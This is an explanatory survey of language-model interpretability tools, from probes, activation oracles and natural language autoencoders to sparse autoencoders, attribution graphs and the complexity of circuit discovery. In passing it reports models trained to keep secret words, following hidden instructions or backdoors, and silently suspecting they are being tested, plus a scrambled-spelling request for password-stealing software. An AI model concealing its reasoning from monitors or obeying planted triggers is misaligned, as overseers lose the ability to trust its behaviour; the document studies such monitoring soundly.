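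This is also a worst-case result. If the base contains only plain facts and rules of the form "if these are true, then that is true", deriving the consequences is tractable. Levesque's explicit belief also takes less computation to check, and his test is tractable when the sentences are in a standard form. More computation is needed when agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs, as a chess program might if it modelled what its opponent expected. Lorini and Romero's procedure for logics of this kind keeps memory use within a fixed power of the problem's size, but its running time may exceed that limit.

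Derivation can also attribute beliefs to a system that it doesn't have. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine whether the queen move forces a win, so a program that stores both would count as implicitly believing the right answer. But the program may have a credence of only 0.8 because it hasn't computed the answer. Language models also miss simple consequences of information they contain. A log that included those consequences would describe an ideal reasoner with the model's information, and could be wrong about the model.

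### Propositional probes

A standard probe tests for one statement that a researcher has chosen in advance. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, found a way to read off several statements by building them from parts. Suppose a model has read "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." One probe picks out the names and another picks out the occupations. There are four ways to pair a name with an occupation, so a further test has to determine which ones belong together. As Chalmers explains, it relies on an earlier discovery that when a model connects two things, their activations share values in a particular "binding subspace". The output is a short log:

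WorksAs(Greg, nurse)
WorksAs(Laura, physicist)

This saves a lot of work. With 50 names and 50 occupations there are 2,500 possible statements, which would otherwise need 2,500 probes.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes still worked on the same facts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. The decoded statements also stayed faithful to the text in three settings where models respond unfaithfully to it: hidden instructions in the prompt, backdoors (triggers planted during training) and gender bias. So a model can apparently represent the facts correctly and still give an answer that conflicts with them, and a thought log ought to show this kind of conflict.

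The probes work only with a fixed list of relations and properties. They could perhaps list where the chess pieces stand, but they could not find a model's goals, because researchers train probes on examples with known answers and nobody has independent knowledge of those goals. Friedman and Duede add that a probe for truth may have learned to detect something that usually goes along with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. They cite a 2023 probe trained on affirmative sentences that failed on sentences containing "not".

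The method also assumes that the model keeps a representation of the facts in its activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested this with stories about objects moving in and out of seven boxes, and found that models did not consistently encode the overall state of the boxes. If a model works out what is in a box only when a question requires it, a log of its active attitudes will omit some facts even from text the model has just read.

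### Activation oracles

More recent tools produce ordinary English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is a further-trained copy of the model it examines. The researchers run the original model on a prompt and record its activations. They then give the oracle a question preceded by placeholder tokens and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions.

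The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review was positive, and the rest asked the oracle to predict the words that came before or after the activations. This took little compute by the standards of the field. For Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, training took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

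The oracle was tested on models that keep secrets. In a game called Taboo, each of 20 models gave hints about a word it had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The gap was much smaller, 59% to 52%, on a test in which models followed hidden instructions. Methods that prompt the model without looking inside it did at least as well as the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

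In another test, researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food or board game, and then gave a model only the words "My name is" and a person's name. The oracles named the right fact from the activations about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts were stored in the weights and did not appear in the prompt, so an oracle can recover some stored knowledge if the prompt activates it. The 14% is low compared with the fine-tuned models' own answers, which were right for over 80% of open-ended questions about these people. But the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so they may not have learned the facts very securely.

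Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and give answers even when they have little evidence, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. Another problem is text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone, without revealing anything about how the model processed it.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix some of these faults. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from the activations in the first, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text alone. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The share of answers free of invented details rose from 68.8%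 to 84.6%, after adjusting for the greater room for error in more specific answers. However, they describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that the oracles "still hallucinate frequently".

They also found that asking repeatedly helps. On their version of Taboo, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They then asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This left answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. For 1,000 items, the oracle would give 466 right answers without the filter. With it, 194 answers would remain, 183 of them right. The filter makes the log much more faithful but removes more than half of the correct entries.

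### Describing activations without a question

The tool used in the Russian discovery is a *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. One receives an activation and describes it in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together, rewarding descriptions more the closer the rebuilt activation was to the original. The trained autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but this score doesn't show what the rest contained.

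In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match. They then turned both versions back into activations and shifted the model's own activations in the direction of the difference between the two. This changed the rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house". The description therefore included something that influenced what the model wrote, though that one activation probably didn't contain the model's whole plan.

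The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. They found such signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. But on an evaluation about blackmail, the model voiced it more often than the tool detected it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 samples apparently missed the few places where the suspicion showed.

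The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The unreliable details are a serious problem for anyone who wants a log like the chess one. These tools tend to get statements like "The program is planning an attack with its queen" right, but the log needs the exact square and a credence of 0.8. The researchers warn that their measure of suspicion is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to a test.

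More training does not necessarily help, because it rewards a description for how well the activation can be rebuilt from it, not for whether it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. A description could single out an activation without explaining it, as a postal address identifies a house without describing the people inside. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the training compares each description with a single activation and never requires the description to rule out a rival account. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges claims one by one, since a good score for a whole description doesn't show which of its sentences are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tried deleting single claims to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more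 damage on average, but the results were too noisy to be much use for checking individual claims.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reward to model the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather than the original's single best guess. The new reward can distinguish between two descriptions that lead to the same best guess when one fits a much wider range of activations. In tests on three families of open models, it limited the growth of false claims during training while keeping the gains in usefulness.

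Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing this throughout training led to fewer false claims, but the descriptions became vague and hedged. For a passage about an event run by a Korean language programme, the tool produced phrases like "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only in the last fifty steps of training made the descriptions more accurate with a small increase in vagueness.

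The same study has some of the best evidence that these tools find things a model can't or won't report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a writer's age group, native language or historical period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so for these questions, having a stronger model read the text would have been more useful than interpreting Qwen3-8B's activations.

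Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions show why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong answer, and asked whether the mark had caused the error. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, whatever changes the researchers made. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, even a complete log of what was active would not answer the question, and removing the mark and running the model again would be quicker.

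The original tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so for a conversation of 1,000 tokens it would produce half a million tokens for a single layer, or about three working days of reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging over 16 tokens at a time would cut the 1,000 descriptions to 63. The best length for a stretch depends on what the researcher is looking for. The secret word in Taboo showed up mainly at one token, at the start of the model's reply, and the tool found it less often as the stretch got longer. When Qwen had invented a fact, the signs were spread over the whole invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the stretch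 became longer than the passage.

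## Why a more complete explanation can be less useful

An exact copy of a network is the most complete possible account of it, since it contains every weight and gives the same output for every input. But it explains nothing, because whatever was puzzling about the original is just as puzzling about the copy. At the other extreme, anyone can read and act on a one-line summary such as "this network refuses harmful requests", but the summary is wrong whenever the network complies with a cleverly worded harmful request.

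Adding detail to an explanation of a neural network usually makes it more accurate, but also longer, and past some point readers learn less from it. The main obstacle here is the explanation's length rather than the computation needed to produce it.

### How detail can make an explanation worse

A reader can take in only so much. Suppose a network has 50 layers, and about 100 features are active in each layer at each token of a 1,000-token text:

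100 × 50 × 1,000 = 5,000,000

Someone reading one entry a second, day and night, would need 58 days to read the whole list. If each layer is 8,192 numbers wide, the list is still about 80 times shorter than the raw activations. But it doesn't show how the entries affect one another, and 5 million entries form about 12.5 trillion pairs.

Irrelevant details can also mislead readers into thinking that they mattered. To remove them, the philosopher Michael Strevens starts with a description of the causes that guarantees the outcome, then deletes details or makes them vaguer for as long as the description still guarantees it. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. Suppose a red cricket ball weighing 160 grams breaks a window at 20.3 metres per second. The explanation can leave out the colour and replace the exact weight and speed with "heavy enough and fast enough". Strevens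 considers an explanation that includes the colour worse than one that doesn't, even for a reader with unlimited patience.

Leaving out details can even add information. For example, the statement "A ball this heavy breaks the window at any speed above 15 metres per second" applies to many throws that an exact description of one throw doesn't cover.

The most active features in a network may not be the ones that most affect its output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Reaching the answer, Sacramento, requires connecting Bryant to Los Angeles and then to California. The researchers switched off one feature at a time to measure its effect on the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature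 for the Los Angeles Lakers was in the top five by effect but only 70th by activity, and one for California was 97th. The researchers admit that they somewhat cherry-picked this example, but it shows that going through features from most to least active can be a slow way to find the ones that matter.

A short explanation may also not exist. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines and teach them to students, but even with all the weights of the trained network, they can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

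Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go. Any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better, so a short summary describes a weak player. They expect broadly capable networks to be more like Go, because most of what these networks contain comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a network has to store them separately.

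Even a short description may be impossible to understand. When Lillicrap and Kording were writing, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Anyone could read that many numbers in 28 hours, but Lillicrap and Kording say that people cannot understand these compressed networks in any meaningful sense.

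Their argument seems stronger for the facts a network stores than for the way it uses them. A single mechanism might look up thousands of capital cities, and someone could describe it without listing them. Training can also simplify a network's mechanisms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples abruptly begins to handle new ones, typically while its internal complexity falls. A well-known example is the network that learned clock arithmetic. In neuroscience, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers can describe the activity of all the neurons.

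Both networks are far simpler than a language model. A gas is a more hopeful comparison, because physicists can predict its behaviour from a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be summarised this way, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The same doubt applies to trained networks, whose weights also differ from one another and carry traces of training.

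### When more detail helps

Carl Craver and David Kaplan developed the position that more *relevant* detail makes an explanation better. Critics have accused Craver, along with some other philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms, of believing that more detail is always better. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver denies this and accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) reiterate that an explanation of how something works has to reveal some of the mechanism but doesn't have to describe all of it, and that it isn't better simply because it describes more.

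Which details are relevant depends on the question. In Siegel and Craver's example, someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why it popped, since it shows what would have happened at a lower temperature. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates the fact in mathematical form, and the explanation has to mention molecules. Similarly, someone who asks why a model answered "Austin" may be satisfied to hear that the question was about the capital of Texas. If they want to know whether the model worked this out or memorised it, they need some information about its internal state.

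Strevens would agree that irrelevant detail adds nothing. But neither view gives researchers an easy way to recognise which details of a network are relevant, so they still have to run experiments, as Templeton and colleagues did when they switched features off.

An explanation written in layers can serve several readers at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes simple diagrams with a few labelled boxes, alongside an interactive version that shows the individual features. A reader can start with the boxes and look inside one only when necessary. This works well if the labels are right, but if a box labelled "politeness" also contains features for flattery, a reader who sees no reason to open it will miss them.

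AI systems could also read the entries. At ten tokens each, the 5 million entries come to 50 million tokens, which a team of AI agents could manage. Lillicrap and Kording considered the possibility that only a superhuman reader could understand a trained network. In *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suggest that it may one day be enough for features to make sense to an AI.

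If an AI read the list of 5 million entries, people wouldn't have to, but they would still depend on its summary, which has to be short and therefore incomplete. They would also have to trust the AI. This is less of a problem when they can check the result without reading the whole list. If the AI reports that a certain feature made a model refuse a request, researchers can switch that feature off and see whether the model still refuses. It is much harder to check a report that nothing in the list is worrying.

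### Criteria for a good explanation

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to set out criteria for judging explanations of networks. They were responding to a case in which two groups studied the same model on an algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. The field had no agreed way to choose between them.

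Under their framework, a mechanistic explanation must at minimum be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make predictions that could turn out false. Explanations that meet these requirements can also have "virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, such as accuracy and precision. A more precise explanation rules out more possibilities. For example, "dropped objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall".

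Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues the most important. The first is simplicity, which has several possible measures, such as the number of things an explanation mentions or the number of bits needed to write it down. These measures can rank the same two explanations differently. The next is fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to new data that nobody used in constructing it. The last is being *hard to vary*. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score:

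score = log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity

Suppose an explanation has a complexity of 20 bits and the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data is −10, so its score is −10 − 20 = −30. Adding an exception to cover an awkward case adds 5 bits and raises the logarithm to −8. The new score is −33, so the explanation is better without the exception. If the exception had raised the logarithm to −2, the score would have been −27, which would mean the original explanation had left out something important.

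Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full record of a network's computation on an input its "straightforward explanation". The record is accurate, precise, consistent and causal, and it is even a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But it fails on all three of the virtues that matter most in the framework. It compresses nothing and makes no new predictions, and small changes to single weights would usually leave the network's performance the same. Judging it unfruitful for making no new predictions is a little harsh if the judgment extends to a copy of the network, since anyone can run the copy on a new input and get the right answer, although they can't use it to predict the answer without running it.

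Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assess interpretability methods. They worry that some features in a sparse autoencoder barely affect a model's output, which makes them easy to vary without consequences. Circuit studies tend to explain each behaviour separately, even when two behaviours use the same components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see most promise in compact proofs, which trade the length of a proof about a network against the tightness of its guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to apply these proofs to much larger models.

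The framework treats simplicity as a sign that an explanation is true. This may be a mistake for some networks, even though simplicity is useful to readers. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers using several rough methods at once. For 36 + 59, some features look up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the total. As with the clock-arithmetic network, the simpler explanation, that the model adds and carries, would have been wrong.

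### Sparse autoencoders and the price of detail

The sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of features, makes the trade-off explicit. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder takes the list of activations at one token, x, and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. It does this much as a neuron would, but also adds a constant to each sum.
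2. The decoder has a direction for every feature, which is a list of numbers as long as x. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, plus a fixed list, to get a reconstruction, x̂.
3. Training adjusts both parts, over a great many tokens, to make the loss as small as possible.

The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

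The squared difference between x and x̂ measures inaccuracy, and the total strength is a proxy for the length of the explanation. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily length is penalized. The measure of strength also accounts for the size of each feature's direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions huge.

For example, suppose two features with a total strength of 3 leave a squared error of 1. Adding a third feature with a strength of 0.6 would reduce the error to 0.8.

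| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 |
| Three features | 0.8 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 2.6 | 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.16 |

Training favours three features when the penalty is lower but two when it is higher, even though three would be more accurate. The network's activations are the same in both cases, so the number of features in the explanation depends partly on a setting the researchers chose. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, on their own scale for activations, because dictionaries with a low loss at that setting tended to have readable features. They had little confidence that it was the best choice.

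*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports results for dictionaries of three sizes. Many features in the larger ones were "dead", meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in activations at a single layer, so up to 35% of the variation at that layer may have been missing.

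### What a full dictionary would cost

In May 2024, Anthropic described these results as "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states halfway through its computation. The technology news site The Decoder quoted the company's warning that finding all the features with the methods of the time would be "cost-prohibitive", because it would take vastly more computation than training the model did. A method that needed less computation would remove that obstacle, but the full dictionary of features would still be too long to read.

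A larger dictionary can also split or omit features found in a smaller one. For example, a general feature for San Francisco can split into separate features for landmarks and neighbourhoods. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that only seven of 22 safety-related features from the 1-million dictionary reappeared in some related form in the 34-million one. This is one reader's tally, and some of the missing features may have split into narrower ones that were hard to recognise. Still, someone who relied on a particular feature to warn of deception, for example, could not assume that a more complete dictionary would include it.

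By 2026, researchers still used sparse autoencoders but had mostly stopped treating a full dictionary as the goal. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over each conversation turn, giving readers one list of features per turn instead of one per token. The May edition reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour, which could help researchers decide which features to study. Other groups again study single neurons, translate activations into English, or train networks to be sparse from the start.

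### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which ones caused which. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, are an attempt to show this for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations at one place, a transcoder imitates the MLPs' computation. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of every MLP from that layer onwards. The researchers then replaced the MLPs with the transcoder to get a more readable "replacement model".

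They estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for an open model with 2 billion weights would take about 210 hours on one high-end chip. For a model with 9 billion weights and a transcoder with 5 million features, they estimate 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long.

The replacement model doesn't always behave like the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Matching the original is also difficult because small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

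To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct for these errors by adding whatever the transcoder missed at each point and copying the attention patterns from the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly. The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other parts of the graph but have no interpretable causes or meaning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of about 22%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

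Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation the features account for. The completeness score is the share of the important inputs in the graph that come from features rather than errors, so a partly explained step still earns partial credit. The replacement score counts only paths that run from the prompt to the output entirely through features. If features supply 80% of the input at each of two steps, only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the paths through both steps meet that condition. In a representative comparison, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gave almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

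Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, keeping only the parts with the most influence on the output. They give figures for a prompt in which the model has to complete an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

The last 99 nodes add about a tenth as much per node as the 28 that took the graph from 27 to 55. This is only one prompt, but the researchers find they can generally cut the number of nodes about tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Their default setting, which they acknowledge choosing by hand to keep graphs readable, gives the graph with 55 nodes.

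Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so Lindsey and colleagues group related features into "supernodes". When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", their diagram shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also shows a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A diagram with a handful of boxes was enough to predict the effect of a change inside the network, which would have been harder to see among the 5 million entries of a full list.

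Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers themselves judged what counted as satisfying, so the figure is rough. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but boring. The completeness scores therefore apply to the large graphs, but most readers will see only the simplified diagrams.

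The graphs leave out some important parts of the model's computation. They don't explain why the model attends to one token and not another. For example, when asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model chose B. The graph traced this to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they can miss cases where a model invents an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features. In another test, the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Anyone checking a model's safeguards would particularly want an explanation for prompts like this.

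Larger dictionaries would fill some of these gaps but can make the graphs harder to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature responded to only some of the contexts in which the model says "during". Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. They also showed signs of being slightly worse at predicting how changing one feature would affect later layers, although they reproduced the activations more accurately.

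Shortening a graph can also make it less faithful to the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to follow. But in the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

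## How hard it is to find the smallest circuit behind a behaviour

Pruning an attribution graph to 55 nodes makes it readable, but fewer nodes might be enough. Finding the smallest circuit may take an impractical amount of computation, even if that circuit is small. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are intractable unless P equals NP. Their theorems are about multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons. The MLP blocks in a transformer have the same structure, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

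### Sufficient circuits

In these theorems, a circuit is a set of neurons that connects a network's input to its output. Researchers test it by setting the output of every other neuron to zero. The circuit is *sufficient* if it still gives the same output as the whole network. The whole network is always sufficient, so a useful search also needs an upper bound, u, on the number of neurons in the circuit.

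A *local* circuit has to match the network only on inputs the researcher supplies, while a *global* circuit has to match it on every possible input. For example, a circuit for addition might give the same answer as the network to 36 + 59 but not to 36 + 58, which would make it locally faithful on the first input but not globally faithful.

Some researchers object to this test because zero is an arbitrary value that a neuron might rarely have in normal use. A common alternative, activation patching, uses activations recorded on other inputs instead. Adolfi and colleagues analysed that version too and found the search is still NP-hard.

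### Finding a circuit for one input

The local search problem is to find a sufficient circuit within a given size bound, for a given network and a single input. This problem is *NP-complete*, which means that we can check a proposed circuit quickly, in this case with only one run, and that finding one is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Most of the proofs in the paper translate a problem that is already known to be hard into a question about a network. The charity that wants the smallest team covering forty skills makes a simple example. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 if its inputs reach a threshold and 0 otherwise, and someone builds this network:

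- One input neuron is on.
- Sixty applicant neurons each turn on when the input neuron is on.
- Forty skill neurons each turn on if at least one applicant with that skill is on.
- One output neuron turns on only if all forty skill neurons are on.

A sufficient circuit must include the input neuron, the output neuron, all the skill neurons and enough applicants to cover every skill. If there are 40 skills and the smallest team that covers them has nine people, the smallest circuit has 1 + 9 + 40 + 1 = 51 neurons. A tractable method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find the smallest team.

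Other networks can be harder to shrink because their neurons cancel each other out. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three neurons that contribute 1, 3 and −3. Removing the second changes the output from 1 to −2, and removing the third changes it to 4, but removing both leaves it at 1. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that all three were necessary. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether it is tractable to find a sufficient circuit, of any size, that has no smaller sufficient circuit inside it. It is tractable to find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential, but this is a much weaker requirement.

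### Finding a circuit for every input

A network with 100 on-or-off inputs has 2^100 possible input combinations, or about 10^30, so nobody can check a global circuit by running it on all of them. One combination on which the circuit and the network disagree is enough to reject the circuit, but there may be no quick way to confirm that no such combination exists.

The global search belongs to a class called *Sigma-2*, which contains questions with this form:

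Is there a circuit of at most u neurons such that, for every input, the circuit and the network agree?

The global search looks for a circuit that works on every input, so each proposed circuit must be checked to make sure no input breaks it. In an NP problem, a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global search is complete for the class Sigma-2, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists think Sigma-2-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, though nobody has proved it.

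Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global search partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit looks faithful on the test data but fails elsewhere. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes such failures and cites work in which a common method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. These illusions are only weak evidence that computational hardness is the cause, because a circuit that fits a thousand prompts could fail on the next one even if global search were tractable.

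Counting the sufficient circuits would also be useful, because a partly random search is more likely to succeed if there are many of them. For a given input, counting them is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Seinosuke Toda's 1991 theorem implies that a tractable way to count them would make every Sigma-2 problem tractable too. Counting the circuits that work on one input is therefore at least as hard as finding a circuit that works on all inputs.

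### Approximate answers

Even a circuit that is only nearly the smallest is hard to guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation guarantee and found that no tractable method can offer any of them for sufficient circuits.

A method might guarantee a circuit at most, say, ten neurons larger than the smallest. If a tractable method did this, someone could use it to find the smallest team by joining eleven copies of the charity network to a final neuron that turns on only when all eleven outputs are on. The resulting circuit would have at most ten extra neurons across the eleven copies, so at least one copy would have none and would show the smallest team.

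Another guarantee would let the researcher choose a percentage, such as 1%, and get a circuit within that percentage of the smallest size. Ruling this out does not by itself rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most five times the smallest size. If the charity keeps choosing the applicant who adds the most missing skills, for example, its team is guaranteed to be at most about 4.3 times the smallest size.

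The remaining guarantees allow for occasional failures. A method could always be fast but wrong in a small number of cases, it could make random choices and be right with high probability, or it could always be right and usually be fast. The last two depend on chance, and ruling them out requires assuming that randomness does not make NP-hard problems tractable, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. The theorem rules out the first kind only when the errors are very few compared with the number of possible networks, so it doesn't rule out a method that fails on one network in a hundred.

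### Shallow networks and small circuits

Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard even for shallow networks such as the charity network, which has only two layers between its input and its output.

Even a search limited to very small circuits can take too long. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 8 × 10^17 sets of five neurons, and a computer testing a billion sets per second would take 26 years to try them all. For sets of ten, it would take about 87 million billion years. The number of sets grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of neurons in the network and k is the number in the circuit, so each extra neuron in the circuit multiplies the work by a factor that grows with n.

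Some problems have methods that avoid this. Computer scientists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable*, or FPT, if a method solves it in time

f(k) × n^c

where c is a fixed number and f can be any computable function of k, even one that grows extremely fast. A method that took 2^k × n steps would need only about 10 million steps to find a circuit of ten neurons among 10,000. Doubling the size of the network would double the work, whereas trying every set of ten would take about a thousand times as long.

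The standard example of a problem that seems to have no such method is *Clique*, the task of finding k people in a large group who all know one another. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if an FPT method for it would give one for Clique. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if many quantities are small at once, including the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight, and the circuit's depth, width and total size.

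The list doesn't include the network's width. A network that is both shallow and narrow has few neurons, so someone could try every circuit. The hard cases are therefore wide networks, and a layer in a large language model can contain thousands of neurons.

### Other questions about a network's neurons

Adolfi and colleagues apply the same analysis to other questions that researchers ask. In this table, "tractable" and "hard" describe the worst case.

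| Question | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most u neurons include part of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
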